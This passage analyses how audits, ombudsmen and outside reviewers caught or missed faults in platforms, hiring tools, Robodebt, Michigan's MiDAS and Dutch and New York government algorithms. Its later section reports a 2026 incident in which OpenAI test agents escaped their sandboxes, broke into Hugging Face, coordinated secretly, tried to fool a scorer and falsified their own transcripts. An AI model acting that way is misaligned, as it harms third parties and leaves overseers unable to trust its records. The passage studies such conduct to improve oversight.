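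The companies published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024. All 19 platforms and search engines except Wikipedia received negative conclusions, according to the magazine Compact (2026). In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 received negative opinions. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports clearer progress, with negative opinions falling from 11 to 6 per cent between the rounds and fully positive ones rising from 72 to 79 per cent. KPMG's percentages appear to count opinions on single obligations. A platform can meet most of its obligations and still receive a negative overall result because of a few failures.

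The fall from 11 to 6 per cent may mean that platforms fixed some of the faults. It could also reflect the four platforms audited for the first time, or a change of auditor, such as the one at X (formerly Twitter). X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, had been more critical than others in the industry and had faulted the company on matters that the Commission was already investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X hired BDO instead of working towards FTI's recommendations.

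KPMG (2025) found that the first report on X, at 350 pages, was the longest for any platform. The second, published by X (2025), has 86 pages, though a shorter report is not necessarily weaker. Other auditors can see that the firm that criticised X lost the work, even if a company can have good reasons to replace an auditor. Under the DSA, auditors have the same incentive to please their clients as auditors in Gujarat had under the old rules.

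Evidence about changes beyond compliance is weaker still. *The Digital Services Act*, a study by the European Partnership for Democracy and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared the platforms' own risk reports from 2024 and 2025. It found no meaningful development in how the platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. Those reports are separate from the audits, and a platform could change its software without reporting it. But if the first round of audits had led companies to rethink these risks, the change should have appeared in the second set of risk reports.

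### Whether the tools became fairer

Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to 13 of the 25 audit reports they had from 2023. The follow-ups did not show whether the hiring tools had improved, which repeated audits should do. Some auditors appeared to reuse data from the period covered by the previous year's audit, while others used new records or mixed old and new. The reports often gave no version number for the tool. In 62 per cent of audits, the researchers could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool.

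If an employer's impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85 in a year, the vendor may have repaired the model, but the employer may also have moved its cut-off, pooled its data with other companies or advertised a different job. The re-test of face-analysis products could rule out most such explanations because the researchers ran the same photographs through each new version. The hiring audits have no equivalent fixed test. Several employers and auditors also posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, so anyone who had not saved a copy lost the earlier figures. Another report disappeared from its website before the researchers collecting the audits had properly saved it, so they could not verify its figures and left it out of their data.

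To address many of these problems, Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register each audit with the city before using a tool, keep old reports online, identify the tool's version, and report selection rates for applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. This would remove most of the uncertainty about who has to comply.

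These changes would produce better paperwork, which is mainly what the New York studies have measured. The studies give strong evidence that published audits are scarce, incomplete and often uninformative, but they cannot establish what share of the city's hiring tools discriminate or whether that share has changed since 2023. To find out, the DCWP or another body with legal powers would have to draw a random sample of employers, including those that consider themselves exempt, and compare the tools' scores with what happened to the applicants.

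## Government systems examined by ombudsmen and audit offices

Ombudsmen and audit offices can obtain government records that the researchers studying New York's hiring tools never saw. They usually cannot order an agency to do anything, so what happens after a report depends on the agency, its ministers and sometimes a court. Their investigations also establish dates that show how long a fault lasted before anyone stopped it.

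### Robodebt and the averaged income

In 2016 the Australian government began using software to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Australians came to call the programme Robodebt. The software compared the income people had declared to Centrelink, the federal benefits service, with what they had declared to the tax office. A mismatch could produce a debt notice with a 10 per cent recovery fee, according to ZDNet.

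The tax office held one income figure for the whole year, but a benefit payment depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. The software spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the other half. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is $560 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150.

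| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | No claim | $560 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | No claim | $560 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | $135 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | $425 |

She declared her income correctly and owes nothing. The software calculates a debt of 13 × $425 = $5,525, or $6,077.50 with the recovery fee. To disprove it, she has to find payslips or bank statements, perhaps several years old, that show when she earned the money. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits rarely do.

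In May 2020 the government confirmed that averaged tax data were not a sufficient legal basis for a debt. It expected to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts, and later raised that count to 507,000.

### Why the first review did not stop Robodebt

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, first reported on the scheme in April 2017, less than a year after it began. The report criticised unclear letters and poor help for vulnerable people, and the agencies accepted its recommendations. But the Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the agency held when it raised them. By that test, the woman's bill for $6,077.50 counts as accurate until she produces her payslips. The report did not settle whether the law allowed averaging.

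A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, provided part of the explanation in July 2023. It reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office during the 2017 review. The office could have gone further than it did, because it has the power to declare an agency's conduct contrary to law, which it later used against another benefits system. Ministers and officials went on to cite the 2017 report in the scheme's defence, although the review had asked mainly about letters and customer service.

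Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings or apply their reasoning to other people, so each ruling helped only the claimant who brought the case.

Two test cases in the Federal Court had more effect. Madeleine Masterton brought the first in early 2019, and the agency recalculated her debt to zero before a judge could rule on it. In the second, the government conceded in November 2019 that it had no valid basis for the debt it had demanded from Deanna Amato, and that month it stopped raising debts from averaging alone. A class action then produced A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. Lawyers reopened that case after the Royal Commission showed what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government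 agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

ZDNet describes a second Ombudsman's review, in 2021, which found that the agency kept collecting many doubtful debts for months after the software was stopped. The agency had not marked in its records which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to check by hand. The agency said that its system could not easily freeze only the debts from this programme. The Ombudsman thought it should have suspended collection on all of them. The government accepted seven of the nine recommendations and "noted" the other two.

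Averaging therefore ran at full scale for about three years, even though government lawyers had identified the problem before it began. Detecting the problem earlier would have helped only if someone had also been willing to act.

### A law that changed when the software did not

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, fail to apply for enough jobs or break other conditions. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, imposes the penalties. Someone who builds up enough demerits enters a "penalty zone". In that zone, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After a third failure the agency cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

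Until 8 April 2022, Services Australia had to impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect that day replaced "must" with "may", according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). An officer who rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. In explaining the bill, the government gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

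The software had no place for that second judgment. An officer decided whether the excuse was reasonable, and if the officer recorded that it was not, the software cancelled the payment at once. Officers did not consider the new question on their own initiative either. Although a person took part in every case, the decisions were unlawful because nobody made the judgment that the law required.

In April 2021, while DEWR was preparing the bill, Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on this and other points was "critically important". Four days later, after the two agencies had met, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing practice and that it understood there would be no effect on Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no record of further questions. Inside DEWR, policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the software worked,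 while the lawyers assumed that policy staff understood what the new wording meant.

Quality checks missed the fault for a related reason. DEWR tested whether new software releases followed the business rules, and Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support. Both agencies believed the rules matched the law, so an automatic cancellation looked correct to them. The invented benefits agency would have the same problem if it re-ran 1,000 stored claims and every result matched a policy that Parliament had since changed.

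Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The fault had gone undetected for about 17 months, and it continued for almost ten more after the lawyers noticed it. The Ombudsman left open whether DEWR should have paused at the first warning, but thought DEWR had no good reason to wait once it had the draft advice. While DEWR waited, job seekers bore the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. In the deterrence model, this is a case where the party that can repair a flaw does not bear the loss from it.

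DEWR did not publicly announce the pause at the time, and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman's investigation therefore did not discover this fault or cause the pause.

### Counting and compensating those affected

The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 decisions because some people lost their payment more than once. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642 people, apparently because the Ombudsman's report prints footnote number 2 directly after 964. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* seems to reach 1,009 by adding 45 people whose payments the software cancelled under a different section of the law after the July pause.

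Even the correct figure covers only one kind of cancellation. In the second report, the Ombudsman says it is aware of concerns about another kind, which applies when people do not re-establish contact within four weeks. The report cites a Guardian article with an estimate of more than 300,000 unlawful cancellations, which the Ombudsman did not verify.

First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, but an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service over roughly the same period. The software treated everyone in the penalty zone alike, so the disparity probably arose before people entered it. Private employment providers decide whether to record the demerits that can put someone in the zone, and the second report found that Services Australia and DEWR overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions.

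DEWR began contacting people in June 2025, more than three years after the first unlawful decisions could have been made. By 1 December, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. That is roughly four weeks' benefit at 2025 rates, with little or nothing added for missed rent or money borrowed to get by. People could claim more through a separate application.

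DEWR recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964. It reasoned that the others had lost nothing if an officer using the new discretion would have cancelled their payments anyway. The Ombudsman objected that these payments had still been stopped unlawfully, and that DEWR was asking people to reconstruct their circumstances from up to three years earlier because of its own mistake. He found the approach neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR's argument makes some sense as a way to estimate financial loss, but it requires officials to guess what an officer would have decided at the time.

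The system had other faults. One error put people in the penalty zone before they had completed a required assessment. It affected 88 job seekers and lasted from the system's launch in July 2018 until staff found it in May 2024. Fixing two earlier errors introduced another, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. An independent review by the consultancy Deloitte, completed in June 2025, concluded that nobody could give assurance about the integrity of decisions made by the system in its current form.

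Parliament had anticipated some of this in the 2022 amendments, which also required DEWR's head to issue a set of digital protections covering, among other matters, natural justice and freedom from bias. More than three years later, DEWR had drafted the protections but not issued them. It had postponed them after the Robodebt inquiry to fit in with new government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have adopted the protections and revised them later.

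### Michigan's fraud findings

Three years before Robodebt, Michigan made a similar mistake. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. One method spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so a person who had lost a job halfway through seemed to have hidden income. When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes through an online account the person no longer used. It could treat a failure to answer as fraud.

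Michigan's penalties were far harsher than Robodebt's recovery fee. The state could demand the benefit back plus four times its value, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. It could also take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Claimants sued in federal court in 2015. Later that year, the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings without human involvement. It then re-examined 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made that way and reversed about 93 per cent of them. It found errors less often in cases where staff had taken some part, but still in more than four out of ten. This comparison does not precisely measure the value of human checking, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

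The agency's review overturned 93 per cent of the fraud findings. This figure is not an error rate for all the claims MiDAS processed, and it does not measure how much fraud the software missed. But the agency had good reason to defend its earlier decisions, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the number it got wrong.

In a 2017 settlement of the federal case, the agency committed to the review and to keeping people involved in fraud decisions. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million. The software had made fraud findings alone for about two years, and the people affected waited at least seven years for this compensation.

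### The Dutch test of nine algorithms

The investigations in Australia and Michigan followed visible harm. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the central government spends money and carries out policy, instead started with a list of basic requirements for algorithms. The government had no such list, so the court's auditors developed one in 2021 in consultation with many public bodies. They then used a risk analysis to select nine algorithms from nine organisations for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

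The criteria fall under five headings, which the Algemene Rekenkamer (the court's Dutch name) sets out in the full report:

- governance and accountability
- the model and its data
- privacy
- management of the IT systems
- ethics

Some of the nine systems were simple, such as one that helps to send traffic fines to the right address. Others automated part of a decision. Three met the requirements and six did not. The systems used by the police, the migration directorate and the agency for identity data each failed on several points, according to the trade magazine Computable. Across the six that failed, the auditors found risks including poor monitoring of performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

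The auditors did not choose the nine algorithms at random, so the six failures do not show that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are unsound. A failure also does not prove that an algorithm harmed anyone. The auditors found too little ongoing control of bias in the police system, which predicts where crimes are more likely so that officers can patrol there. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the responsible minister pointed out that the auditors had not examined the algorithm in more depth and could not conclude whether its selection criteria had been discriminatory.

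The minister asked the police to tighten their procedures for recording bias checks, and a police working group took up the court's recommendations. But in a later answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the minister disputed part of the test because the auditors had applied the GDPR, the general privacy law, instead of the Dutch act on police data, which she considered the right one. She said nobody could predict whether the result would have differed under that act. Her objection concerns privacy and does not answer the finding about bias, but it shows why auditors who write their own criteria need to settle which law applies first.

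One organisation, the Social Insurance Bank, had stopped using its algorithm, which assessed applications for personal care budgets. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), this also has risks, because staff must do more by hand and receive fewer warnings of possible misuse. A reviewer who counts every withdrawal as a success would overlook these risks.

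An audit of one algorithm can concern many people. The court tested only the rules that calculate housing benefit, which are part of a system that also handles three other benefits. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the four benefits together pay €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems, of which 167 were still experimental. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks, and only 5 per cent, about 22, appeared in the public algorithm register. The report also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. The figures are self-reported and cover a different set of systems from the nine audited in 2022, so they cannot show whether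 that audit improved practice.

### New York City's own use of AI

In February 2023, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City government's use of AI. It covered the child welfare agency, police, schools and buildings department from January 2019 to November 2022. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that none of the four had a formal policy for tracking the purpose or outcomes of its AI tools, and that only the child welfare agency kept detailed records of them. The Comptroller's office later examined how the city enforced its law on hiring tools.

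The police department said that a federal institute had evaluated its facial recognition tool. The auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided what level of accuracy they would accept. The buildings department let approved inspectors use AI to examine facades but did not consider itself responsible for overseeing this, so it did not know which tools they used.

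The public list of tools was also incomplete. City agencies reported 23 tools for 2020, but the city published only 16. The education department had not reported software that writes personal lesson plans for pupils.

The Comptroller recommended that the city adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in policy, and put policies in place to close them. That October the city published a plan with 37 actions, which the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) describes. According to Smart Cities Dive, a follow-up audit on 27 August 2026 found that by April the city had only "partially implemented" each of the three recommendations. The technology office still had no requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for ensuring data quality, and it had not finished its work on monitoring accuracy and bias.

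More than three years after the first audit, much of the system relied on agencies' cooperation. Agencies reported their own tools, and risk assessments were advisory or voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but without a complete inventory nobody can tell whether this reflects better reporting or more AI. The city council had also ordered the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess tools and handle complaints. By the time of the follow-up, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

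Gaps in governance are easier to document than the harm that may result from them. A separate audit, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System*, found that the chatbot on the city's services portal seemed unable to give accurate or consistent information.

### Who found the faults and what agencies did next

| Fault | Began | First identified | Stopped | Time in use |
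|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | 2016 | 2014, by government lawyers | November 2019 | About 3 years |
| Michigan's automated fraud findings | October 2013 | By 2015, through claimants' complaints and lawsuits | 2015 | About 2 years |
| Australia's unlawful cancellations | April 2022 | September 2023, by outside lawyers | July 2024 | 27 months |
| Australia's early entry to the penalty zone | July 2018 | May 2024, by DEWR staff | June 2024 | Almost 6 years |

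No ombudsman or audit office was the first to identify any of these four faults. The Dutch and New York audits did find weaknesses on their own, but these were mostly missing controls, and the published findings give no start dates for calculating detection times. The longest-lasting fault in the table affected 88 people, while Robodebt affected several hundred thousand. Faults with few victims may last longer because they produce few complaints, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

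Agencies accept recommendations much more often than they can show that they have carried them out. The Australian government accepted seven of nine recommendations after the 2021 Robodebt review. DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the first report on the compliance framework on the day it came out (*Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). Four months later, the Ombudsman could verify that DEWR had followed one of them by keeping the cancellations paused. Others called for yearly training or continuing assurance, which take longer to judge. New York had fully carried out none of its three recommendations after three years. The Dutch follow-up describes steps by the police but gives no completion rate.

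These shares are hard to compare because one recommendation may require a leaflet and another a new system of governance. "Partially implemented" can describe either a first draft or a nearly finished reform. The Ombudsman's first report recommended that the two Australian agencies produce a one-page guide to staff roles and a plan to find and correct errors across the entire framework. An agency that completed only the guide would have implemented one of those two recommendations without addressing the larger problem.

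Specific changes are also hard to credit to any one review. Robodebt ended amid litigation, and DEWR paused its cancellations before the Ombudsman knew about them. The second Australian report probably increased the pressure on DEWR over compensation, but by then DEWR had already paid most of the people it judged eligible.

### Faults that nobody has found

When a person's wages covered parts of more than one benefit fortnight, Australian agencies had to divide the income between those fortnights. From 2003, they did not do this as the law required, and they became aware of the error only in October 2020, according to The Mandarin's *Services Australia in ombud hotseat over unlawful income apportionment*. About 100,000 actual and potential debts needed recalculation, and the Ombudsman said nobody knew how many other people might have wrong debts or underpayments.

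If the agencies had first looked into the error in 2025, any study written before then would have left it out. Detection times from known cases are therefore too short on average. Suppose 100 faults begin on the same day, and at the end of each year reviewers have a one in ten chance of finding each remaining fault. After five years they will have found about 41, which will have lasted 2.8 years on average. The average for all 100 will eventually be ten years, so a report based on the 41 would make oversight look more than three times as fast as it is.

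Case reports also cannot show what share of government systems are faulty, because reviewers tend to choose systems that have drawn complaints or look risky. Auditors could estimate that share by selecting systems at random, as in the Brazilian audit lottery, if they had a complete list to draw from. Neither New York City nor the Dutch government had published such a list.

Even a randomly chosen audit would miss a fault like the unlawful cancellations if the auditors compared the software only with the agency's own rules. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions advises agencies to begin tests with the legislation, repeat them whenever they modify the system, and monitor decisions for as long as the system is in use. Nobody modified the cancellation software when the law changed in April 2022, so a new release would not have prompted a test. The agencies needed to test the software in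 response to the change in the law.

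## Outside reviews of AI laboratories

The companies that build the most advanced AI models now let them work on long tasks as agents, programs that carry out one action after another, such as running code or fetching files, without anyone approving each step. People usually judge an agent's conduct afterwards from its transcript, which can run to millions of fragments of text. This is similar to re-running the benefits agency's stored claims, except that an agent may be able to alter its own record.

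Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo sells evaluation services and so stands to gain from the argument, but an incident in July 2026 supports it.

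### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in sealed environments and without the safeguards it applies to its commercial products. Agents got out of these environments and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, played a smaller part.

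The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. The effort gained them nothing, because most already had an answer that the program would have accepted.

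OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the test runs, but they decided it did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July.

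About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response, and says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know what the agents' messages meant. Knowledge was split between teams, as it was when Australia unlawfully cancelled benefits.

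### Three reviewers and six days

OpenAI and METR agreed on 29 July that outsiders would answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request records from the company.

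The reviewers relied on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do.

At first OpenAI supplied only about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. METR tested how complete this collection was by choosing 15 messages about the attack and looking for the agents that had written them, and it found three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the collection held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search, whose rules the reviewers knew, to choose almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. The reviewers took 100 random messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and identified the probable source of six more.

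The extra records changed the findings. The reviewers did not learn until their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this if they had kept to the original plan of a single visit ending on 31 July.

### Gaps in the findings

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false entries. The false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents had also gained control of the system that stored the message board a day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule this out.

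The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the reviewers estimated the times from clues in the text. In tests against known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. Most of the sequence is therefore reliable, although the order of a few events may be wrong.

A more serious weakness is that three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages, made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent under study had acted deceptively. The reviewers saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis had lied to them,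 but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

Other gaps came from the agreed scope. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a wider inquiry that METR would like to see, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the causes. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

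METR's outside review differs from OpenAI's account on two important points. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that broke into Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted information about the scorer. If METR is right, hiding the solutions more carefully would not remove the main motive. OpenAI also reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that the logging system kept working and accurately recorded false information. But someone who read only OpenAI's report could easily conclude that the transcripts were reliable.

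### Who controlled publication

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. It also cut details of how the research model was trained and used. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore see where some information was removed, but they have to trust METR that the other removals were not important to the conclusions.

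METR also disclosed that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting reviewers after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR took no fee, but it still depends on companies for access.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* at the online forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms. The reader wanted reviewers to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested the law should require this for serious incidents.

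### What OpenAI changed

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action | Timing relative to the outside review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Blocked the test and cut the network access of its research environment | Before |
| 23–25 July | Shut down the research model and related models, and stopped training them | Before |
| By 26 August | Paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run | During |
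| By 26 August | Required monitoring of chains of thought in reinforcement learning and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools | During |
| Announced 26 August | Began to write clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run | During |

The first two steps cannot have resulted from the outside review, which had not yet begun. The others might have, but OpenAI attributes its new safeguards to the incident "and, separately," to the abilities of Astra, its next model. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the review informed its own analysis, but it does not credit any change to METR or Redwood in its plan of action. The reviewers had agreed not to assess the repairs, so they had little opportunity to influence them directly.

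The review's clearest effect was that OpenAI assembled a much fuller set of transcripts after the reviewers showed how much was missing. The incident itself probably led to most of the changes in OpenAI's practice, and the victim's public disclosure may have added to the pressure.

OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No outside reviewer has confirmed this. OpenAI also improved the monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so detecting it in a retrospective test is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

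### New duties and voluntary pledges

METR entered OpenAI by invitation, but some laws could make outside scrutiny compulsory. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine the developer. In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits from 2028. California AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which could help people identify them but would not by itself require a laboratory to accept an audit.

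American AI companies have otherwise only promised to allow outside review. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These "embedded evaluators" would have roughly the same access as an employee. On 29 September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord does not specify who pays the evaluators, what they can see or whom they report to.

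Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team has six members. They have desks, company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. They cannot see customer data or privileged legal advice, and Anthropic generally withholds the design of its models unless there is a strong reason to share it.

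METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks a cut is excessive, without revealing what was cut. These terms give METR considerably more freedom than it had at OpenAI in August. They will not be tested until METR publishes something Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

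On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements may satisfy the White House accord. But he argues that they do not provide the employee-level access that Altman promised, and fears that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge. He acknowledges that this first phase might lead to fuller access.

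A dispute in October showed that formal access may not be enough for outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. An evaluator who can interview anyone will learn less if employees think they could be fired for answering frankly.

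### Secrecy, independence and expertise

Laboratories have good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of a security flaw could help criminals, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators do much to reconcile this secrecy with outside review, because they can study the secret material and publish their evidence and conclusions without revealing all of it. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can give orders, whereas METR can publish a warning but Anthropic decides whether to act on it.

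If a model's design or training contributed to an incident, an evaluator who cannot see the relevant confidential details may be able to describe the model's behaviour but not find its cause. Limiting redactions to fixed categories is better than giving companies a general right to redact, because it makes it harder for them to withhold an embarrassing fact by calling it confidential.

Independence is harder to secure when the company chooses its evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic is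 also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, but it would still decide whom to admit. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to take that choice away from the company too.

The supply of evaluators may limit any such scheme. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable source of income. One small organisation, METR, now works inside Anthropic and is also one of OpenAI's assessors. Its team at Anthropic cannot share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. This protects secrets but makes it harder for METR to notice that two laboratories have the same fault. Large consulting firms could supply more people, but they are more likely to have other business with the laboratories. AI tools can speed up the reading, but the Hugging Face review showed that they need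 a lot of checking.

### Agreed criteria

An audit also needs a standard, and laboratories and evaluators have not agreed on one. In its review, METR answered factual questions but did not give OpenAI a pass or fail. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove in public reports. The proposal addresses the risk that AI models secretly work against their developers.

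Suppose a laboratory claims that it monitors every training run in which a model can use tools. An evaluator picks 200 of the year's 5,000 such runs at random and finds six without monitoring. The claim is false, and the sample suggests that about 150 runs went unmonitored. As with government systems, the evaluator needs a complete list of runs to sample from.

This method works only if the claims are worth testing. A company could promise that it has a monitoring policy, which is easy to confirm, and say nothing about whether the monitors catch anything. Under New York's hiring law, an audit can meet the formal requirements and still reveal little. Evaluators therefore need a say in which claims a company must make. In June 2026, a useful claim would have been that agents in OpenAI's tests could not reach the internet. An internal team had already seen evidence against this, and an evaluator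 with an employee's access might have heard about that evidence weeks before the attack.

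## Public pressure, court rulings and the acceptability of a system

Several of the repairs described so far came after a lawsuit or public outcry, and audits were secondary. A government or company that gives in to such pressure may have corrected an injustice or only ended its own embarrassment. Separating three things that people often call legitimacy makes it easier to judge which happened.

### Acceptance, acceptability and legal validity

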